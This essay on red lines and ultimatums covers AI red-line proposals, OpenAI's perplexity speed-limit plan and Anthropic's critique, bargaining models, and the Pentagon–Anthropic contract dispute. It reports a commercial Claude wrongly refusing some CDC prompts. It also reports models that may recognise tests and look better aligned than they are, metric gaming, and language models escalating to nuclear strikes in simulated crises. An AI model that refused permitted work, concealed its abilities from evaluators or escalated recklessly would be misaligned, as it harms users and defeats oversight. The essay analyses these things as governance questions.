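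Some targets make their gains without crossing the line. The political scientist Dan Altman studied how states took territory from one another between 1918 and 2016. In 112 cases a state seized the land and left its opponent to choose between fighting and accepting the loss, which is known as a fait accompli. Public threats won territory only 13 times. In *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), he argued that states look for gaps in an opponent's red lines, which occur where a line is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify. In the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, the Soviet Union cut the roads and railways to West Berlin without attacking the Western garrisons there. The Western powers flew supplies in, and the Soviets would have had to shoot down aircraft to stop them.

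Even a precise, well-monitored red line can fail to cover every route to the outcome it is meant to prevent. In September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. Analysts took the line to mean roughly 250 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, an amount that international inspectors could measure. Iran kept its stock below that by converting some of the uranium into another form. Meanwhile it installed more and faster centrifuges, which shortened the time it would need to make a weapon if it chose to.

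### Red lines for AI

A red line for AI can limit what people do with a system, what the system itself does, or what it is capable of doing. Limits on use can be very clear. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, but neither government can inspect the other's command system to check. Anthropic's two limits on military use were also of this kind. When a system breaks a limit on behavior, for instance by copying itself without permission, outsiders may not learn of it until the damage is done. A limit on capability can apply before any harm occurs, but it depends on tests, which can be wrong.

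In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, proposed five lines in Beijing. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to copy or upgrade itself unless people have expressly agreed to it and helped
- take actions to unduly increase its power and influence
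- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The line on self-copying stands out most because any self-copying crosses it, whereas words like "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" in other lines leave room for small steps. The line on deception protects the rest, since a system that could hide its abilities would defeat the tests for those abilities.

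As a response, the statement also proposes making access to global markets depend on whether a country's AI rules pass an international audit. The scientists who signed it cannot close a market, though, and a government that closed one would hurt its own companies too.

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in September 2025. It asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The campaign endorses no particular lines, but its examples include bans on mass surveillance and on systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them. It suggests enforcing red lines through a treaty, national regulators and an inspection body modeled on the International Atomic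 Energy Agency.

With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have not reached such an agreement. The organizers have dealt with diplomats from more than twenty countries, and the same risks kept coming up at six workshops, including cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. Their own plan for the end of 2026 was more modest than the public appeal. They sought a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them, and governments would still have to negotiate the red lines after either one. Governments also faced no penalty for missing the date.

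Labs have moved faster and drawn capability lines for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describe dangerous abilities and the precautions each should trigger. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes OpenAI's rule for the most dangerous level of hacking ability, which is to halt further development until the company has specified strong enough safeguards.

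The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework included numbers in its line on self-improvement. A model could cross the line by performing like a superhuman research scientist. It could also cross it by speeding up research until a generation of progress took about four weeks, a fifth of the time needed in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. A lab relying on the second test would have gone through about three generations of models before it could be sure a model had crossed the line.

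Labs can also move their lines when keeping to them would put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI's 2025 framework let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models until it had adequate safeguards, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while others carried on. That may well be true, but it means the pause Anthropic had promised was not worth carrying out on the terms it had set.

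The amount of computation used to train a model is easier to measure than the model's abilities. Anthropic once supported a threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point for regulation in California. On December 4, 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, which McCandlish thinks may affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

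### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI wants to measure something closer to ability. Pachocki proposed an industry limit based on a measure called perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published on November 22, 2026. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, built a broader proposal on his in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

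During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To score it, researchers give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each correct next token. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69 with natural logarithms. Its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time.

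Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI runs the test on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then 47 percent. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or around 50 percent on the same assumption, but does not know what they will be.

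Under his proposal, developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Altman and Brockman agreed that the first threshold should depend on how well people can monitor the models. They complained that OpenAI was making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs kept to comparable standards, and said that pausing work on its most capable models in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

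The proposal leaves out much of what a red line needs. Pachocki gave no number for the first limit, and any number would be somewhat arbitrary, since nobody can say in advance which abilities will appear at which score. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the plan does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. The plan also names no penalty for crossing the limit. If one lab crossed it, the others could cross it too in response, but that would speed up the race they had agreed to slow.

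Comparing labs is possible but difficult. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Microsoft tested its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's sample and scored 0.819. The two companies' scores are directly comparable because their models divide text into tokens the same way, but Microsoft had special access to the sample. Other labs would need a shared test and probably a different unit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build such a test fairly easily.

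### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The most obvious is that loss misses whatever a model gains after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, a model practices tasks and learns from feedback on its results. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* give the figures:

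| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Three successive Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with almost identical losses. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have missed most of the progress in between.

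Kaplan's second objection is that labs could game the measure. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that a lab could change how it trains a model to worsen the reported loss at almost no cost, without making the model any weaker. Larsen and colleagues had given a crude example two days earlier. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite. Auditors would spot that, but a subtler lab could take a model with a true loss of 0.70 and make it assign a probability 22,000 times too low to one token in every hundred. Each of those tokens would add about 10 to the total loss, raising the average by 0.1 and the reported loss to 0.80.

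Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by training the model further to bring out abilities the lab had hidden. Larsen and colleagues warn that it may sometimes be unclear what counts as gaming, for instance if a lab changes how it divides text into tokens. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push labs toward heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and, according to 凤凰网科技, has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic's larger models have scored better on automated tests for misaligned behavior. IT之家 gives misalignment scores that fall from 3.19 for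 Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four models listed, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that more capable models are also better at recognizing when they are being tested, so the scores may make them look better aligned than they are.

These are good arguments against a limit on loss alone, but OpenAI had not proposed one. Pachocki acknowledged that written reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, and both OpenAI essays called for other measurements alongside perplexity. The remaining dispute is over how much weight to give it. Kaplan would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research. These track the dangers more closely but require more judgment, which makes a line easier to weaken in small steps.

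A perplexity limit would also leave a gap like the one in Netanyahu's line. Labs could keep inventing better training methods without using them in a large run, then make up the lost time quickly once someone lifted or broke the limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic also raised this problem. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to restrict research on pretraining methods too. Even without that restriction, they favor the limit if a reasonable third party decides whether a lab has crossed it, because it would still provide more time and labs could improve the standard later.

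Any such referee would need access inside the labs. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and in different units, so nobody can tell from their published curves which company a common limit would stop first. Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors in the labs to check the figures, including those for models that outsiders cannot use.

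## Ultimatums and deadlines

Unlike a red line, which a lab can respect by doing nothing, an ultimatum requires the lab to act by a certain time, so inaction counts as refusal. In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, George and Simons examined seven cases in which the United States used threats to make another government stop or undo something. They call this coercive diplomacy and treat the full ultimatum, with its demand, deadline and penalty, as its starkest form.

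Governments often leave out part of an ultimatum. In a tacit ultimatum, the government sets no deadline but makes it obvious that time is short, for instance by moving troops. In a "gradual turning of the screw", it warns at the outset that pressure will rise in steps, without saying when the target must comply. In "try-and-see", the loosest version, it makes a demand, takes one modest measure and waits for a reaction before deciding on another.

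| Case | What the United States wanted | Ultimatum, stated or tacit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Withdrawal from China | Yes | Failure |
| Laos, 1961–62 | A halt to a Communist offensive | Yes | Success |
| Cuba, 1962 | Removal of Soviet missiles | Yes | Success |
| North Vietnam, 1965 | An end to its campaign in the South | No | Failure |
| Nicaragua, 1980s | A change of government | No | Unclear |
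| Libya, 1986 | An end to support for terrorism | No | Unclear |
| Iraq, 1990–91 | Withdrawal from Kuwait | Yes | Failure |

Ultimatums worked in two of four cases, and milder pressure had no clear success in the other three. Seven cases are too few to show that ultimatums work better, and George and Simons doubt that success requires an ultimatum.

### When an ultimatum provokes

The demand can matter as much as the threat. In 1962 Kennedy asked Khrushchev only to remove the missiles from Cuba. He left Fidel Castro in power and offered substantial concessions in return. In 1941 the United States wanted Japan out of China altogether, and that July it cut off the oil Japan's forces depended on. President Roosevelt had meant to allow some sales, knowing that Japan might respond to a total embargo by seizing the oil of the Dutch East Indies. But Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state,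 refused to license those sales, which made the embargo total. Japan's leaders thought they had to choose between giving up their empire and running out of fuel, and they attacked in December.

The bargaining model from the first section treats the target's resolve as fixed, but George and Simons argue that a bigger demand also makes the target more determined to resist. In the bargaining model, the most B would concede fell from 0.75 to 0.65 because staff might quit. A demand for 0.75 could itself have the same effect if it made B feel that its survival was at stake.

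An ultimatum can fail even when the demand is moderate. The target may think it is a bluff, or may believe it and still refuse because giving way would be humiliating. The target may also strike first, as Japan did. Or it may comply in part, leaving the threatener to decide whether to carry out a severe penalty over what remains. In January 1991, American officials feared a partial Iraqi withdrawal from Kuwait because it could have weakened the coalition against Saddam Hussein. A lab could similarly comply in part by withdrawing a disputed model from some customers but not others.

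George and Simons identify four conditions that seem to matter most. The target believes that the threatener cares more about the issue than it does, that time is short, and that refusal will bring something it can't accept. Both sides also know exactly what would settle the matter. Laos and Cuba met all four conditions, and no other case clearly met more than one. But three of the conditions concern what the target believes. An official drafting an ultimatum often has to guess at those beliefs, while historians can reconstruct them afterwards, when they also know how the crisis ended.

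### Why a sensible party demands too much

In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, governments that make threats are compared to poker players, who can see only their own cards. Even a government that reasons perfectly will therefore sometimes demand too much.

In the first section, A could not tell whether B was weak, with a cost of conflict of 0.25, or strong, with a cost of 0.05. The two were equally likely, and A did slightly better by demanding 0.75 than by asking for a safe 0.55. Suppose instead that B is weak with probability q, and that A can still make only one demand. If A demands 0.75, a weak B accepts, while a strong B refuses and A gets 0.4 from the conflict. A's expected payoff is therefore 0.4 + 0.35q.

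A demand in between makes no sense, because a strong B would refuse 0.65 just as it would refuse 0.75, and a weak B would have conceded more. The bold demand is better when 0.35q exceeds 0.15, so q must be above 3/7, or about 43 percent.

With a 60 percent chance that B is weak, the bold demand is worth 0.61, so A should make it. The demand fails if B is strong, which creates a 40 percent risk of conflict. People who see only the result will probably call A firm if B gives way and reckless if B fights. But A made the same decision on the same evidence in both cases, so one failed ultimatum is weak evidence that the sender was foolish.

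### What a short deadline buys and what it throws away

A does better if it learns whether B is weak or strong before making its demand, because it can then ask a weak B for 0.75 and a strong B for 0.55. With a 60 percent chance that B is weak, A gets 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.67 on average. Making the bold demand without knowing B's type gives A 0.61, so the information is worth 0.06, and A should be willing to wait for it as long as waiting loses it less than that. If A has only an even chance of learning B's type in the time available, the wait is worth 0.03.

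Waiting is most valuable when A is least sure which demand to make. At the threshold of 3/7, waiting is worth almost 0.09. If A is 95 percent sure that B is weak, waiting is worth less than 0.01, so A loses very little from a short deadline.

All of the 0.06 goes to A. A strong B ends up with 0.45 whether it fights or concedes 0.55, so in this example it has no reason to give anything up to signal its strength. A weak B has a good reason to hide its weakness, since it keeps 0.2 more if A mistakes it for a strong one. A can't expect B to reveal its type just because there is more time, so A has to either use the time to look for evidence that B can't easily fake or promise a strong B slightly better terms for proving its strength. In a dispute with a lab, A might ask how many customers would leave, or whether senior staff would resign over the concession. A deadline as short as the 90-minute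 request in the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 model leaves hardly any time for this.

A short deadline does limit the harm that continues while the parties talk, and it gives the target less time to prepare. Suppose a weak B could become strong if it had time to find other customers or hire good lawyers. If that were certain to happen, A would get only 0.55 by waiting, compared with the 0.61 it expects from acting at once. With these numbers, A does better by waiting only if the chance that a weak B becomes strong in the meantime is below one half.

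A deadline can also hold the threatener's own side together. In late 1990 the UN coalition against Iraq moved from tightening sanctions to threatening war after January 15. According to George and Simons, President Bush acted partly because he worried that the coalition would not last long enough for sanctions to work.

### Agreement at the last minute

Experiments suggest that a threatener would often be wrong to conclude that a target is resolute because it has offered nothing shortly before a deadline. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker studied anonymous pairs of people who bargained by computer over how to divide the chances of winning a prize. Pairs that failed to agree within the several minutes allowed lost the chance of the prize. Many settled only in the last few seconds, even when the experimenters changed features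 of the game that affected other results, such as the terms people agreed on.

Lawsuits can also settle close to their deadline, the trial date. Gerald Williams reported in 1983 that 70 percent of the cases in one sample settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 percent on the day of the trial. Lawsuits differ from laboratory games in many ways, and some may settle late because new evidence arrives late. But an AI lab whose lawyers have been silent for weeks may settle on the final day.

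A threatener who shortens the deadline risks ending up with no agreement, even if the parties tend to settle at the last minute. When experimenters put bargainers under more time pressure, opening offers and concessions stayed much the same, but more pairs failed to agree. People who wait until the end to make their last concession sometimes run out of time.

More time can also hurt negotiators. *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) models negotiators who hold private information and lose something by delaying. This loss can make them more forthcoming, which leads to better decisions. A deadline may cause them to stall, where they stop making concessions for a while and resume at the end, or to deadlock, where they stop for good. Extending the deadline hurts them if they are stalling and helps them if they are deadlocked. When their initial disagreement is moderate,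 the best deadline gives them some time to negotiate, but not unlimited time.

A party setting a deadline cannot tell stalling from deadlock until the last moment, because in both cases the other side has stopped conceding.

### Why extending a deadline is costly

The example with A and B assumed that A could make only one demand, but in practice A can make another. If B refuses to concede 0.75, A learns that B is strong. Fighting would then give A 0.4, while B would accept a new demand for 0.55, so A would gain 0.15 by letting its deadline pass.

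A weak B can work this out too. If it expects A to come back with the smaller demand, it will refuse the larger one, because refusing would let it keep 0.45 instead of 0.25. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of an extension, refusing is worth 0.35 on average, so A can demand at most 0.65. If it is certain of an extension, A can get no more than 0.55 from any B.

The deadline is therefore a way for A to tie its hands. It is believable only if extending it would harm A, through lost credibility with B or criticism from its own side, by more than the 0.15 A would gain. A deadline set to the minute, like the Pentagon's 5:01 p.m. deadline for Anthropic, is easier to believe because everyone can see whether it has passed. A vaguer date makes it easier to back down. According to George and Simons, January 15 at first marked only the date after which the coalition might attack Iraq, but it came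 to look like a true deadline as it approached.

An extension can still be the right decision. When A has discovered that B is strong, fighting only to protect the deadline leaves both worse off. But the next target will remember the extension and expect one too. A can limit this problem by announcing the conditions for an extension in advance. If a regulator says it will extend a deadline only for a lab that has handed over its test results, a later extension follows the original terms. A weak lab can't get one merely by refusing, and the regulator learns something from the results.

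### Penalties that rise in steps

A demander whose only penalty is full conflict has to make a very large commitment for any threat to be believable. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an alternative for regulators, which they drew as a pyramid of options. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator tries persuasion. If a firm doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the firm's licence. When the firm starts to comply, the regulator moves back down.

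Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works better when firms know the regulator can escalate to its most severe penalties. A regulator that has only those penalties can do little about the small violations that gradually weaken a red line.

An intermediate penalty also helps A in the numerical example. Suppose A can temporarily suspend B's product, which reduces A's payoff by 0.08, a weak B's by 0.21 and a strong B's by 0.04. A demands 0.75 and announces that if B refuses, it will impose the suspension and then settle for 0.55. By refusing, a weak B would keep an extra 0.2 but lose 0.21 from the suspension, so it concedes 0.75 at once. A strong B refuses, accepts the suspension and then settles. A gets 0.47 from a strong B, compared with 0.4 from full conflict. If there is a 60 percent chance that B is weak, A's average payoff rises from 0.61 to about 0.64.

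The threat of suspension is also easier to believe. Once B has refused, A would save 0.08 by skipping the suspension, but 0.15 by skipping a full conflict, so a smaller loss of reputation is enough to make A carry out its threat. The example assumes that B can't start the full conflict itself. A strong B that could go straight to court would hold out for somewhat better terms.

Even with the pyramid, the target of gradual pressure can mistake a small first step for the most the other side is willing to do. When the United States began limited bombing of North Vietnam in early 1965, George and Simons report, the leaders in Hanoi took it for an attempt to improve the American position before negotiations. President Johnson did not issue an ultimatum. He feared drawing in China and the Soviet Union, so he may have wanted to avoid a threat that he would not fully carry out. But Hanoi saw little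 to fear in the limited bombing.

Escalating in steps also takes time. The EU's AI Act has something like a pyramid, running from information requests through structured dialogue to a recall, and it suits a lab whose paperwork is incomplete. A regulator with good evidence that a released model is already helping someone build a weapon can't sensibly begin with an information request. The case for skipping steps depends on how fast the harm is growing and how sure the regulator is of its evidence. An all-or-nothing demand is hardest to justify when the regulator is unsure and the harm isn't urgent.

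### AI models under a deadline

Governments are exploring AI as an aid to crisis decisions, so it matters how the models respond to time pressure. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

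On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced their intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory. Accidents sometimes made a nuclear-level action more escalatory than the one chosen, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

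Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 ended after 12 to 20 turns at the latest, with victory going to whoever then held more territory. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the wins and losses were:

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

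Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game over mineral rights, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", and won with a limited nuclear strike. In another, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Half of the games with a deadline ended within two turns of it.

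GPT-5.2 also reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a less severe, though still extreme, action that an accident then escalated. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war.

The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 percent of them. No model ever made a concession, even a symbolic one, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions. The most accommodating move any model made was to return to the starting positions.

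Payne also concludes that high credibility on both sides sped up conflict instead of deterring it, but the evidence for this is thin. Two copies of Claude, which found each other highly credible, reached the nuclear level on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, yet they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. The two copies of Gemini, which found each other least credible, reached the nuclear level on the first turn. The behavior each model was known for seems to have mattered more than how credible it was. GPT-5.2 earned a reputation for restraint in the open-ended games, which its opponents exploited.

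The effect of the deadlines is also less certain than the table suggests. Payne did not run the same scenarios with and without a time limit. In some of the deadline scenarios, he also told the models that hesitation meant annihilation or that defeat meant the end of their government, and either message could make a player more aggressive without any deadline. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the messages, though he thinks the consistency of each model's behavior points to time pressure. Each record covers only four to eight games, so a few different results would change the apparent effect of the deadlines.

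These deadlines also differed from an ultimatum because neither side had set them and neither could extend them. The game rewarded territory, which one side could gain only at the other's expense. A player losing near the end therefore had no deal that would leave it better off than fighting. Such deals exist in most AI disputes, so a deadline need not push the weaker side toward a last gamble.

The games are even weaker evidence about human leaders, because no humans played. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, while no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. Earlier research he cites found language models significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Developers have since released newer models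 than the three he tested. His results are more useful to people who evaluate AI advisers, because GPT-5.2 would have looked safe to anyone who tested it only in games without a deadline.

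## The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on the military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government blacklisted it. Nine months later the two sides were still in court.

### From contract to blacklisting

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the history using the two sides' emails and sworn statements. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and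 lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human.

That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon AI contract, which left Michael fewer concessions to offer.

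Around this time, an Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Press reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael later cited the executive's question as a reason for distrust.

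Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. Then he told the company to accept "all lawful uses" by the afternoon of Friday, February 27, or he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and every other federal agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

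Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the 5:01 p.m. deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. It already had a contract to supply the military, as did Google and Elon Musk's xAI. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws, and on March 9, Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

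### The case for each side

Jeremy Lewin, a State Department under secretary, summarized the government's position in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic and the DoW*. The position is that elected leaders and their appointees must control any technology the military deeply depends on. A supplier's terms can change and are open to interpretation, so a commander who relies on the product can't be sure what the supplier will object to next. Unlike Amodei, a president who misuses AI can also be voted out.

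AI makes the worry more serious because a developer can train a model to refuse. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic fixed the problem, but a refusal that only delays a public health researcher could get someone killed in a battle.

Amodei replied that Anthropic left military decisions to the military. He objected to autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable to choose and attack targets on their own, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. He also objected to gaps in surveillance law. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. "All lawful uses" would include compiling such profiles. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had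 led Project Maven, publicly called both limits reasonable, the Los Angeles Times reported.

The policy analyst Dean Ball called Lewin's principle "entirely defensible" but thought the government should have applied it by cancelling the contract and explaining why. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Lewin's argument is a good reason not to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, but it isn't a reason for a company that makes tank parts to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

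### Two threats that undercut each other

The threat to exclude Anthropic is believable if the Pentagon can manage without Claude, but the threat to compel the company makes sense only if the Pentagon can't. Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory".

In the bargaining model, a demander with even odds of winning and a cost of conflict of 0.1 will accept no less than 0.4 of what is at stake. If losing Claude would raise that cost to 0.3, the demander should settle for as little as 0.2. Hegseth praised Claude and brought up the Defense Production Act, which gave Anthropic a reason to think that the Pentagon's cost of conflict was high.

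The two threats could still have worked together. A company that doesn't mind losing the government's business has little to fear from exclusion, but compulsion would stop it from walking away. This works only if compulsion is quick and legally safe, and Hegseth did not try it when the deadline came. The threat of compulsion probably did him more harm than good, because Lin later cited it as evidence that officials didn't really see Anthropic as a danger.

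Exclusion alone was a heavy penalty. Anthropic estimated it could lose several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, at least ten times what the contract could pay over two years. But Hegseth had threatened more than the law allowed. Government lawyers conceded that no statute let him forbid contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. They also told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The overreach still hurt Anthropic, since more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. However, a target with good lawyers will take a threat less seriously if a judge is likely to block it.

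The government's later arguments may also weaken its next ultimatum. In court it said that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on February 27 would not have spared the company. Hegseth had offered a clearer bargain in February, so the later argument probably did not affect Anthropic's decision. But another supplier could now reasonably ask whether accepting the government's terms would protect it.

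Trump also announced the penalty before the deadline, on a day when Michael was saying he was open to more talks. Amodei had already refused, so another hour might have changed nothing, but the next company to face such a deadline has less reason to count on having the full time.

### What going public did

The dispute became public well before the ultimatum. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and news stories quoted Hegseth rejecting AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the publicity.

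Each man then made it harder for his own side to back down. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Amodei's refusal in an open letter, accusing the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". If Amodei had given way after that, he would have disappointed people well beyond his own staff. Hegseth had to consider his other suppliers, because Google and OpenAI could ask for the same limits if Anthropic kept its own. After the deadline he wrote that his position "will never waver" and that the decision was final.

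But on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Despite the public statements, Michael evidently still saw terms both sides could accept, though any deal would have required both men to explain why they had changed course.

The court record does not establish why that deal failed. An article dated the same day disclosed a memo in which Amodei had told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about them was lies. The disclosure can't have helped, since a private channel is less useful when either side's internal messages can leak to the other.

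### Whether the stake could be divided

The two sides mainly disagreed about who would decide how the military could use Claude in the future. They hardly disagreed about what it should do with Claude at the time. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Ball knew of no operation that Anthropic's limits had slowed.

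According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to the company's limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but the offer backfired. Michael described it as an "approval role in the operational decision chain", and the Pentagon wanted to avoid having to phone a supplier during an operation.

The parties could instead have agreed that the limit on autonomous weapons would lapse once Claude passed reliability tests they had both accepted in advance. Nobody would then have needed permission in the middle of a battle, and Anthropic would have kept the protection it said current models required. Amodei's offer of joint research could have led to a similar agreement, but he said the Pentagon had not accepted the offer.

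The two sides came closest to agreement on wording. Michael told Bloomberg TV that the Pentagon had made "a lot of concessions" and that only a few words separated them. Anthropic had already objected, when it refused the offer, that the attached legal language would let the military ignore the safeguards. Both descriptions could be accurate. For example, a hypothetical contract might forbid mass surveillance of Americans "except as permitted by law". Those five words would allow the Pentagon to analyze the purchased records that worried Amodei.

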